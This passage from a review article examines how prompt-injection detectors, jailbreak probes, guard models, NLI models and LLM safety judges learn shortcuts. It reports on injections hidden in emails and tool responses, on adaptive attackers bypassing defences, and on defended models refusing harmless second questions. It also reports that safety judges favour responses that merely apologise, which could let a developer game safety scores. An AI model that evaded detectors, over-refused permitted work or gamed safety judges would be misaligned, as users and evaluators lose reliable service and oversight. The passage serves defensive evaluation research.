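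Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so comparing only those two rates would have made them look sound. The coefficient of one of these six fell to 3% of its original value when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

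Retention measures how much a feature depends on a dataset, but a feature can depend on a dataset without being a shortcut. For example, if only one dataset contained attacks hidden in tool responses, a feature that detected those attacks perfectly would still lose most of its coefficient without that dataset. Since the formula takes the lowest of many ratios, each additional dataset also gives a feature another chance to fail.

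If the 14 features caused the drop, deleting them should have improved the scores on left-out datasets. Deleting them changed the average AUC within the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features compensating, and the paper explicitly doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. That caution seems right, because a probe could still recognise the datasets from the many remaining features, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the shortcut explanation.

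Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving more weight to small datasets, balancing the labels, and training the classifier against a second model trained to identify the dataset. The remedies changed performance on the left-out dataset by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to eliminating the gap.

The largest loss in accuracy came from a remedy in which Fomin removed the 16 combinations of activations that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of attacks in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random combinations instead lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. Some combinations apparently carry information about both the dataset and the attack, so deleting the dataset information also damages the attack information.

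### Unfamiliar attacks, copied text and different definitions

The difficulty of the datasets themselves probably doesn't explain most of the poor results on unseen datasets, because deepset is the only one in the table that also gives poor results when it is part of the training data.

A better alternative explanation is that leaving out a dataset can also remove a type of attack. To check this, Fomin left out whole categories, such as all the datasets with planted instructions. Leaving out single datasets had lowered the pooled AUC by 8.4 points, and leaving out whole categories lowered it by a further 2.8. The effect differed greatly between datasets. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both datasets of that kind were missing, so the type of attack clearly matters there. On LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the related datasets were missing too, which suggests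 that the probe had been learning something misleading from them.

Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels, where knowing the source isn't enough to determine the label, so recognising the dataset can't be the whole explanation either. The probe must have learned something specific to each dataset, perhaps the phrasing of its attacks or its standard for what counts as an attack.

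Copied text may also inflate test scores. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100.0% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of three attack types missing from training. The prompts come from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts in the random split had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, are exact copies of prompts in another dataset. When one dataset is left out of training, copies of its prompts remain in the others, which makes the gap look smaller.

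Testers can check separately for near-identical prompts shared between the training and test data. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes two tests run with each evaluation of its detector. One keeps near-identical prompts on the same side of the train-test split, and the other leaves out whole datasets. If a detector passes the first test but fails the second, shared prompts alone don't explain its trouble with new sources.

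Datasets also differ on what a detector should flag. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks for universal ones, meaning text that works with any harmful request. About a third qualified. Many of the others were roleplay stories meant to produce explicit content. A detector that ignored those stories would be wrong by the earlier collection's labels but right by the narrower standard.

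Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much a classifier's score can depend on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard sorts prompts into safe, unsafe and controversial, and users choose whether to treat the controversial ones as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The report uses F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and is 100 when both are perfect. On the Aegis benchmark, the 8B model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. These differences of 12 to 15 points come only from how controversial prompts are treated, since the model is the same. The headline average of 90.0 over seven English benchmarks uses the better mode for each, while either mode alone averages about 86.

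### A claim of memorisation

Definitions probably also explain a result that looks like contamination (test material in a model's training data). *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2, an open detector for prompt injections. The detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the researchers, some of which may resemble public attacks, but an F1 of 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors. Neves and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of memorisation.

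But JBB-Behaviors consists of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and a plain harmful request isn't a prompt injection. Fomin found that the same detector flagged none of the harmful requests in two other datasets, but caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and all the attempts to extract a password. A detector that responds to prompt injections rather than harmful requests would produce this pattern without memorising anything. Neves and colleagues don't show that the detector's training data contained the 50 prompts.

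Their own detector's F1 was 0.92 on the 50 prompts they had used to choose its threshold, but only 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors. That is not much better than the 0.667 a program would score by flagging everything in a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Every model listed was less accurate on the new prompts, and the model that did best on the public prompts had the largest drop.

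These accuracies are hard to compare because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A model that lets almost everything through therefore scores better on the public set. Young also reports each model's overall detection rate, which can be used to calculate approximate rates for the two sets. The last column gives ranges because the number of correct answers on the 10 harmless prompts is unknown.

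| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public (calculated) | Detection rate, new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

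Qwen3Guard-8B did perform much worse on the new prompts, detecting only about a third of the harmful ones, compared with about nine in ten from public collections. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it detected roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent decline comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

Young's new set is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young wrote the prompts, possibly in styles expected to succeed. The comparison also doesn't establish why Qwen3Guard-8B did so much worse. Young considers training on the public prompts a possible cause but says the data can't prove it. The new prompts might also just be harder. A model trained on similar prompts could rule that out, as one did for Fomin's datasets, but none is available for Young's.

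Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, but a model whose score drops little on unseen prompts can still perform badly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, yet it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless ones.

### Checking the training data directly

Published training data can show whether a detector has seen the test material. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined PIGuard, a detector whose published training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. With the threshold set to give 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA's test half, more than any of the other 14 detectors in the study. It caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, where they sit in records that an AI agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and bank transactions.

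PIGuard hadn't seen the attack texts in BIPIA's test half, so its 95.1% score didn't come from memorising the answers. But it had trained on the other half, which contains the same kinds of emails, tables and code, with attacks inserted in the same way, so 95.1% is an ordinary held-in score.

Liu also tested whether having seen an attack text in training helped PIGuard catch it in new surroundings. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack texts, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in product names within the records of a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with an attack text it had seen and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't. Because only nine texts were new to it, the comparison could miss a modest benefit from familiarity, but there is no sign of the large benefit we would expect if PIGuard had memorised the attacks.

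The form of the input seems to matter more. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and all of those in the shop records. Liu searched the detector's main sources of such examples and found no text from either benchmark. On BIPIA, the detector caught only 37.7% of attacks.

This complicates the usual advice to test on data the detector has never seen. Both of Horizon-Labs' benchmarks were new to the detector, but they resembled its training data in form. Fomin similarly argues that testing on a left-out dataset will underestimate how far performance drops in use if the remaining datasets were made in the same way.

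### Splitting the test by date

Another way to separate training from test data is by time. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A random split would have hidden this, because it would have put later jailbreaks into the training data.

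The researchers then retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts, as if those labels were correct. With 0.1% false positives, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that stayed fixed. Retraining on human labels gave the same 99.7%. Retraining on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, it couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

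A split by date doesn't separate sources. All the jailbreaks came from two collections, and the harmless prompts came from a third, WildChat, throughout the ten months. A detector that recognised WildChat prompts would therefore have done well in both February and December. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were also built by combining 76 templates, sampled by their popularity on a website at the time, with different harmful requests, so many of the later attacks used text that the detector had already seen.

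Piet and colleagues tested the self-updating detector on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods of generating jailbreaks that were absent from their dataset. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. The 99.7% is good evidence that retraining can keep up with gradual change in familiar kinds of attack, but it would be a bad estimate of performance on a new kind.

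### Attackers who adapt

All these tests use fixed collections of attacks, whereas a real attacker can change an attack that fails and try again. If a detector catches 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts for the same chance.

Fomin treats robustness to adaptive attackers as a separate property that leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't measure, and cites work in which such attackers bypassed twelve published defences. Liu also used only fixed attacks, and therefore calls the detection rates measured for PIGuard, Horizon-Labs and the other detectors upper bounds. Piet and colleagues assume attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. A detector could score equally well on familiar and unfamiliar datasets and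 still have a weakness that a persistent attacker would find. Finding it takes people or programs that attack that detector and can see how it responds.

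## Matched examples that separate the concept from the cue

Tests at new hospitals and on new datasets change many things at once, so a lower score can have several causes. A matched pair consists of two examples that differ in only one thing, either the intended concept or the suspected cue.

| What the tester does | Correct answer | Answer from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cue and changes the concept | Changes | Stays the same |
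| Keeps the concept and changes the cue | Stays the same | Changes |

Matched examples can change either the concept or the cue while keeping the other fixed. Srikanth and Rudinger changed the concept by rewriting premises. DeGrave and colleagues changed the cue by swapping markers, and the MedQA-MM repairs did so by lengthening answer options.

Good evidence that a model has learned the concept needs both kinds of pair, because a bad model can pass either test alone. A filter that flags every prompt passes the test that changes only the cue, since its answer stays the same. A filter whose answer flips after any edit passes the test that changes the concept.

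### Word overlap without entailment

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models would miss such differences because the models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains the hypothesis's words. They built HANS to check for three versions of this shortcut. This is the test on which D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models varied so much.

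| Shortcut: the premise entails... | Example where it fails | BERT's accuracy where it works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

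HANS has 30,000 examples generated by a program from sentence templates. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test but averaged about 55% on HANS. It answered "entailment" on about 93% of the HANS examples, so it wasn't guessing, even though its average was close to chance for two labels. The average alone doesn't show this, so researchers need to report the score for each half separately.

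HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers who passed some easy control questions scored 76% on HANS, while crowd workers in an earlier study scored 92% on MultiNLI. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the HANS crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's lopsided errors.

The training data explains much of the problem. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these 133 by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction, and still keep the overlap rule.

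The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's score on all six parts of HANS rose to 100%, while its MultiNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MultiNLI score was therefore almost the same for a BERT that failed half of HANS and one that answered all of it correctly.

That mastery relied partly on another shortcut. In a further experiment, the added examples included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then got 0% of the entailed passives right, down from 100% before the extra training. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". When the researchers left out the non-entailed passives instead, BERT got 0% of those right. It did better on other sentence types. On one kind of sentence with a relative clause, its accuracy rose from 1% to 93% even though the added examples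 contained none of that kind.

BERT dates from 2018, but models trained the same way still have the problem. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinarily trained BERT models scored 10%, 1% and 5% on the three parts of HANS where the shortcuts fail. The best repair that preserved accuracy on the entailed examples raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS, though that answer is correct for only half the examples.

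Large language models learn from far more than one NLI dataset. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on HANS and four other NLI benchmarks. The models did poorly on HANS when the prompt contained no worked examples and much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the training data they checked, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the better scores. But they scored HANS as a whole, so their results don't show whether the remaining errors follow the overlap shortcuts.

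### Small edits to existing test items

HANS tests three suspected rules with artificial sentences. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from items in an existing test set. An expert edits an item slightly, usually in ways that change the correct answer, and the edited versions form the item's contrast set. For example, one original sentence correctly said that two similar chow dogs were face to face in a photo. Changing the dogs to cats, or "two" to "three", made the sentence false but left most of its wording intact.

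Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets (none of them NLI), and the scores of leading models fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. To check whether the edited items were just harder, the researchers also took four of the tests themselves, and nobody answered items they had edited.

| Dataset | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Model's drop | People's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
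| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Perspectrum (arguments about a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Quoref (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop on IMDb but may explain nearly half of it on Quoref. So without the human scores, the model's fault on Quoref would have looked about twice as large.

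The researchers also measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. BERT's consistency on IMDb was 77.8%, so it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. That is almost exactly the sum of its error rates on the original reviews (6.2%) and the edited ones (15.8%), so it hardly ever got both wrong. In roughly one pair in five, BERT gave the same label to a favourable review and an unfavourable one.

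Most edits took one to three minutes, so an expert could make about 1,000 in a week or so. Gardner and colleagues recommend that builders release contrast sets with a new dataset, before researchers draw conclusions from its ordinary test. The models they tested are from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current systems.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers do the editing. For SNLI, workers kept each hypothesis and revised its premise twice, once to make each of the other two labels correct, so each hypothesis appears with three premises, one for each label.

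A model that ignores premises gives the same answer for the original pair and both revisions, so it is right exactly once. It gets one revision right if it got the original wrong, and neither otherwise. A hypothesis-only model that scores 69.0% on the original pairs should therefore score (100 − 69.0)/2, or 15.5%, on the revised premises. The one Kaushik and colleagues trained scored 15.4%.

BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs and 54.3% on those with revised premises. By the same formula, a model that reached 90.4% without using the premise would have scored 4.8% on the revised pairs. BERT must therefore have used the premise heavily, which agrees with Srikanth and Rudinger's later result for RoBERTa. The drop of 36 points suggests that it also relied on the hypothesis. Other workers confirmed the labels of the revised pairs, but those pairs may still have been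 harder than the originals.

BERT scored 64.6% on revised premises after training on 8,300 pairs, most of them revised, but only 44.6% after training on the same number of original pairs. The model trained on original pairs did better on original pairs, scoring 77.8% compared with 73.5%, so choosing by held-in score would again have selected the worse model.

### Harmful prompts rewritten as harmless ones

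The same approach works for jailbreak classifiers. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Each probe learned from one malicious and one harmless dataset, and its held-in accuracy exceeded 98%.

The probes did much worse on other datasets. The table shows results for two of the seven language models. In every case, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

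| Language model | Malicious training data | Held-in accuracy | False-positive rate, Dolly | Detection rate, HarmBench | Detection rate, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

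These drops are far larger than the ones Fomin found by leaving out one dataset at a time, but the test is also harsher, because Fomin's probes still had 16 datasets to learn from. With one dataset per label, a probe can separate the labels perfectly by recognising the dataset, as the early COVID-19 models could. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and Alpaca consists largely of commands, so a probe could have learned to tell questions from commands. It would then have treated AdvBench's harmful commands as harmless.

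Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count only words and short word sequences. Most scored above 95% on held-in prompts, and the lowest scored 84%. As with a hypothesis-only baseline, this shows that the datasets permit a shortcut, but not that the probes use it.

To test the probes, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These "cleaned" prompts are harmless but keep the form of the request, which is the suspected cue.

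The paper is inconsistent about what its scores for the cleaned prompts mean. In one passage, Wang and colleagues expect a probe that understood harm to score low, which implies that the score is the share of prompts flagged as malicious. Elsewhere, they interpret the low scores as harmless prompts mistaken for malicious ones, so the score must be the share correctly passed as harmless. Only the second meaning fits the next experiment, in which GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts and the scores rose to between 83% and 100%. Under the first meaning, the probes would have flagged nearly all the harmless prompts after rewording, the opposite of what the researchers conclude. The table therefore uses the second meaning to convert the scores of probes trained with Alpaca to false-positive rates.

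| Language model | Malicious dataset | Held-in accuracy | False-positive rate, cleaned | False-positive rate, cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
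| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Across all the datasets in the study, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts, which kept the form of the harmful originals but not the harm. They flagged almost none of these harmless requests once the form was changed too. Together, these results are strong evidence that the probes were responding to form rather than harm.

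Some of the effect may come from the rewriting. GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A probe might flag such phrases because they are odd, and the second rewrite may have made them more natural. The experiment also did not test the probes on the original harmful prompts after GPT-4o had reworded them. The case that the probes depend on form would be much stronger if they stopped flagging those prompts, while continued flagging would mean that they also respond to harm itself.

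Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each prompt was malicious, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But this test used the original prompts, on which the probes also did well. Asking about the cleaned prompts would show more clearly whether the models' own answers depend on harm.

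### Harmless prompts that contain alarming words

A tester can also keep an alarming word but make the request harmless. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, includes prompts such as "How to kill a Python process" (a process is a running program). Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a similar test, NotInject, for prompt injection detectors. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one of the words, a third with two and a third with three.

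None of the four open detectors tested scored above 60% on NotInject, which contains only harmless prompts, so each flagged at least 40% of them. Li and Liu compare this with 50% for random guessing, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 100%. The scores are only meaningful alongside detection rates on real attacks. LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject but missed too many attacks.

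NotInject doesn't include matching versions of its prompts with the alarming words removed. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides such versions for 113 harmless prompts that each contain three alarming words. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with alarming words | Same prompts, words removed |
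|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of prompts, and the last two from matched pairs. In the unmatched comparison, LakeraGuard's false-positive rate is 49 points higher on prompts with the words, but removing the words from those same prompts lowers it by only 11. Something else about these prompts must account for most of the gap, unless the deletions left broken sentences that LakeraGuard also flagged. For ProtectAI v2, the matched comparison confirms a large effect of 30 points. Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they attribute up to 50 points to a single inserted word, because each prompt contained three of the words and the figure comes from the unmatched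 comparison.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put NotInject's words into harmless prompts for six applications, such as a travel assistant and a Python tutor. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the Python tutor prompts and 82% of the travel assistant prompts, so its average across the applications would be a poor guide for someone deploying it in either.

Another of their results is probably an error. In five applications, InjecGuard, a detector that Li and Liu had trained to avoid over-defence (false alarms set off by such words), flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of the attacks. Reversing its answers would make it almost perfect, so swapped labels are a more likely explanation than over-defence. Swapped labels could also explain why Fmops flagged nothing in this study, although it flagged 65% of ordinary harmless prompts in Li and colleagues' test.

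### The second question in a prompt

Some developers fine-tune the language model itself to resist injected instructions instead of using a separate detector. In many of the training examples, the attack comes after the legitimate text, so the model can learn to use position as a cue for an attack.

Li and colleagues tested this by putting two harmless questions from the same benchmark into one prompt. The table shows how often each model refused the first and second questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. StruQ and SecAlign are two such defences.

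| Model | Refused the first | Refused the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The undefended models, which serve as a control, refused few questions in either position, so the second questions weren't inherently objectionable or confusing. With StruQ, Llama 3's accuracy was 60% on the first question and 5% on the second.

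Whether such a refusal is an error depends on where the second question came from. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one part of its input and to treat the other part as data. Refusing the second question is a mistake if a user typed both, but ignoring it would have been correct if it had arrived inside a retrieved document, however harmless it was. A model can reject most attacks either by tracking where instructions come from or by refusing whatever comes last, so a high attack rejection rate doesn't show which it learned.

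The same models reacted much less to alarming words. The largest increase over the undefended version was 12 points, for Mistral with StruQ. Mistral with SecAlign refused none of the 113 prompts. A tester who looked only for keyword shortcuts would have missed the larger problem.

### Judges that prefer an apology

In many safety evaluations, a language model judges which of two systems' responses is safer. If the judge relies on a cue, the evaluation measures that cue, even if the two systems don't rely on it.

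Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges with pairs of responses that had the same content but different wording. They took a response, such as a list of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, and made a copy that was identical except that it began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. They asked the judges which of the two was safer and counted "tie" as the right answer.

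The researchers report the share of verdicts for the apologetic copy minus the share for the original. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 points, so it almost always called the copy safer. GPT-4o scored 83, while Command R, a model from the researchers' own company, Cohere, scored −49 because it more often chose the original. Only Command R Plus, at −2, was nearly neutral. Even if an apology made harmful content very slightly safer, that wouldn't explain why the judges disagree about which version is safer.

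The effect is smaller when the responses differ in more than the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared pairs of systems, then added the apology to every response from one system in each pair. This shifted that system's win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order in which a judge saw the responses shifted win rates by up to 29 points. Repeated runs of the same comparison changed win rates by less than one point, so these shifts aren't random variation. A developer could therefore make a model appear safer by training it to apologise more often, without reducing the harmful content.

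The usual check on a judge is how often it agrees with people. These judges agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time, and those that agreed more weren't reliably more resistant to these changes. This is because agreement has the same weakness as any held-in score. If most of the safe responses in the comparison set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by looking for apologies. A panel of three judges chosen to have opposing biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and order still influenced its verdicts. The judges date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may behave differently, but a high rate of agreement wouldn't show that they do.

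### Marks left by the edits

The value of a matched pair depends on the edit changing only the concept. Kaushik and colleagues checked this by training BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones. It was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the workers' edits had left recognisable traces. A model trained on the revised reviews could learn to treat them as a separate category and keep using its old shortcut everywhere else. On the NLI pairs, BERT did little better than always giving the most common answer.

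Language models also leave traces in the text they write. GPT-4o wrote the cleaned prompts in Wang and colleagues' study and most of the material in CAPTURE. It also had one of the lowest false-positive rates in CAPTURE (3% to 13%), and Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge that it may have had an advantage in judging its own text.

A control edit can reveal part of this problem. The tester makes a change of the same size that affects neither the concept nor the suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches of an X-ray. If the model's answer changes just as often, it is reacting to editing in general. Human scores on the edited items, like Gardner and colleagues', help rule out the separate possibility that the edits made the items harder or their labels wrong.

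### Cues that nobody has listed

Testers can only build pairs for cues they have thought of. HANS covers three forms of word overlap, and its sentences contain none of the crowd workers' habits that Gururangan and colleagues found, so a model could pass it and still treat "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. Gardner and colleagues write that a contrast set can show that a model fails near a given example, but can't confirm that the model is correct on every nearby case, because nobody can write them all.

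Programs can extend the list. Li and Liu fed every word and word fragment in their detector's vocabulary to the detector one at a time. None of these is an attack by itself, so any that the detector flagged was a likely shortcut. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged items and added these to the training data. This method finds suspicious words without anyone having to guess them, but it tests only single items. It would have missed the position cue in StruQ and SecAlign, and it would miss a phrase that the detector flags only when its words appear together.

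## Experiments on models known to have learned the wrong thing

When a search for shortcuts in an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model has none or the search missed them. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building a model with a known fault and checking whether a detection method finds it. If they also run the method on a model without the fault, they can measure its detection rate and false-positive rate, as they would for any classifier.

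### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on images with planted cues. For a classifier that judged bone age from hand X-rays, the researchers pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto every training image of a child who hadn't reached puberty. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background as the cue. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photos of dogs.

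They then checked that each model had learned its intended fault. They added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved with every cue.

The study graded three kinds of explanation. The first is the heat map, or saliency map, which DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 models. The second is the concept score, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user has defined. The third lists the training images that most influenced an answer. The table shows how similar the heat maps were for the tag on hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 means identical. The ranges cover four ways of making the maps.

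| Comparison | Similarity | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | The map finds the tag |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | The map gives no warning |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | False alarm |

The heat maps highlight the tag when a tagged image is available, but they also highlight it for a model that doesn't use it. On the dog photos, the simplest method's map matched the tag better for the model that didn't use the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71). For background blur, all the heat maps performed poorly even when the tester knew about the cue.

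Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the maps don't reveal an unsuspected cue. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 there, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues. But a developer usually has one model and no sound copy to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag.

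The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some got a warning about possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
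| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating, but only to a 3, which wouldn't stop a deployment.

### Sounds that occur together

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to name cues nobody suspects. The method finds the moments in a recording that most affect a classifier's answer and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of the same class. A concept counts if at least three of the six models produce it.

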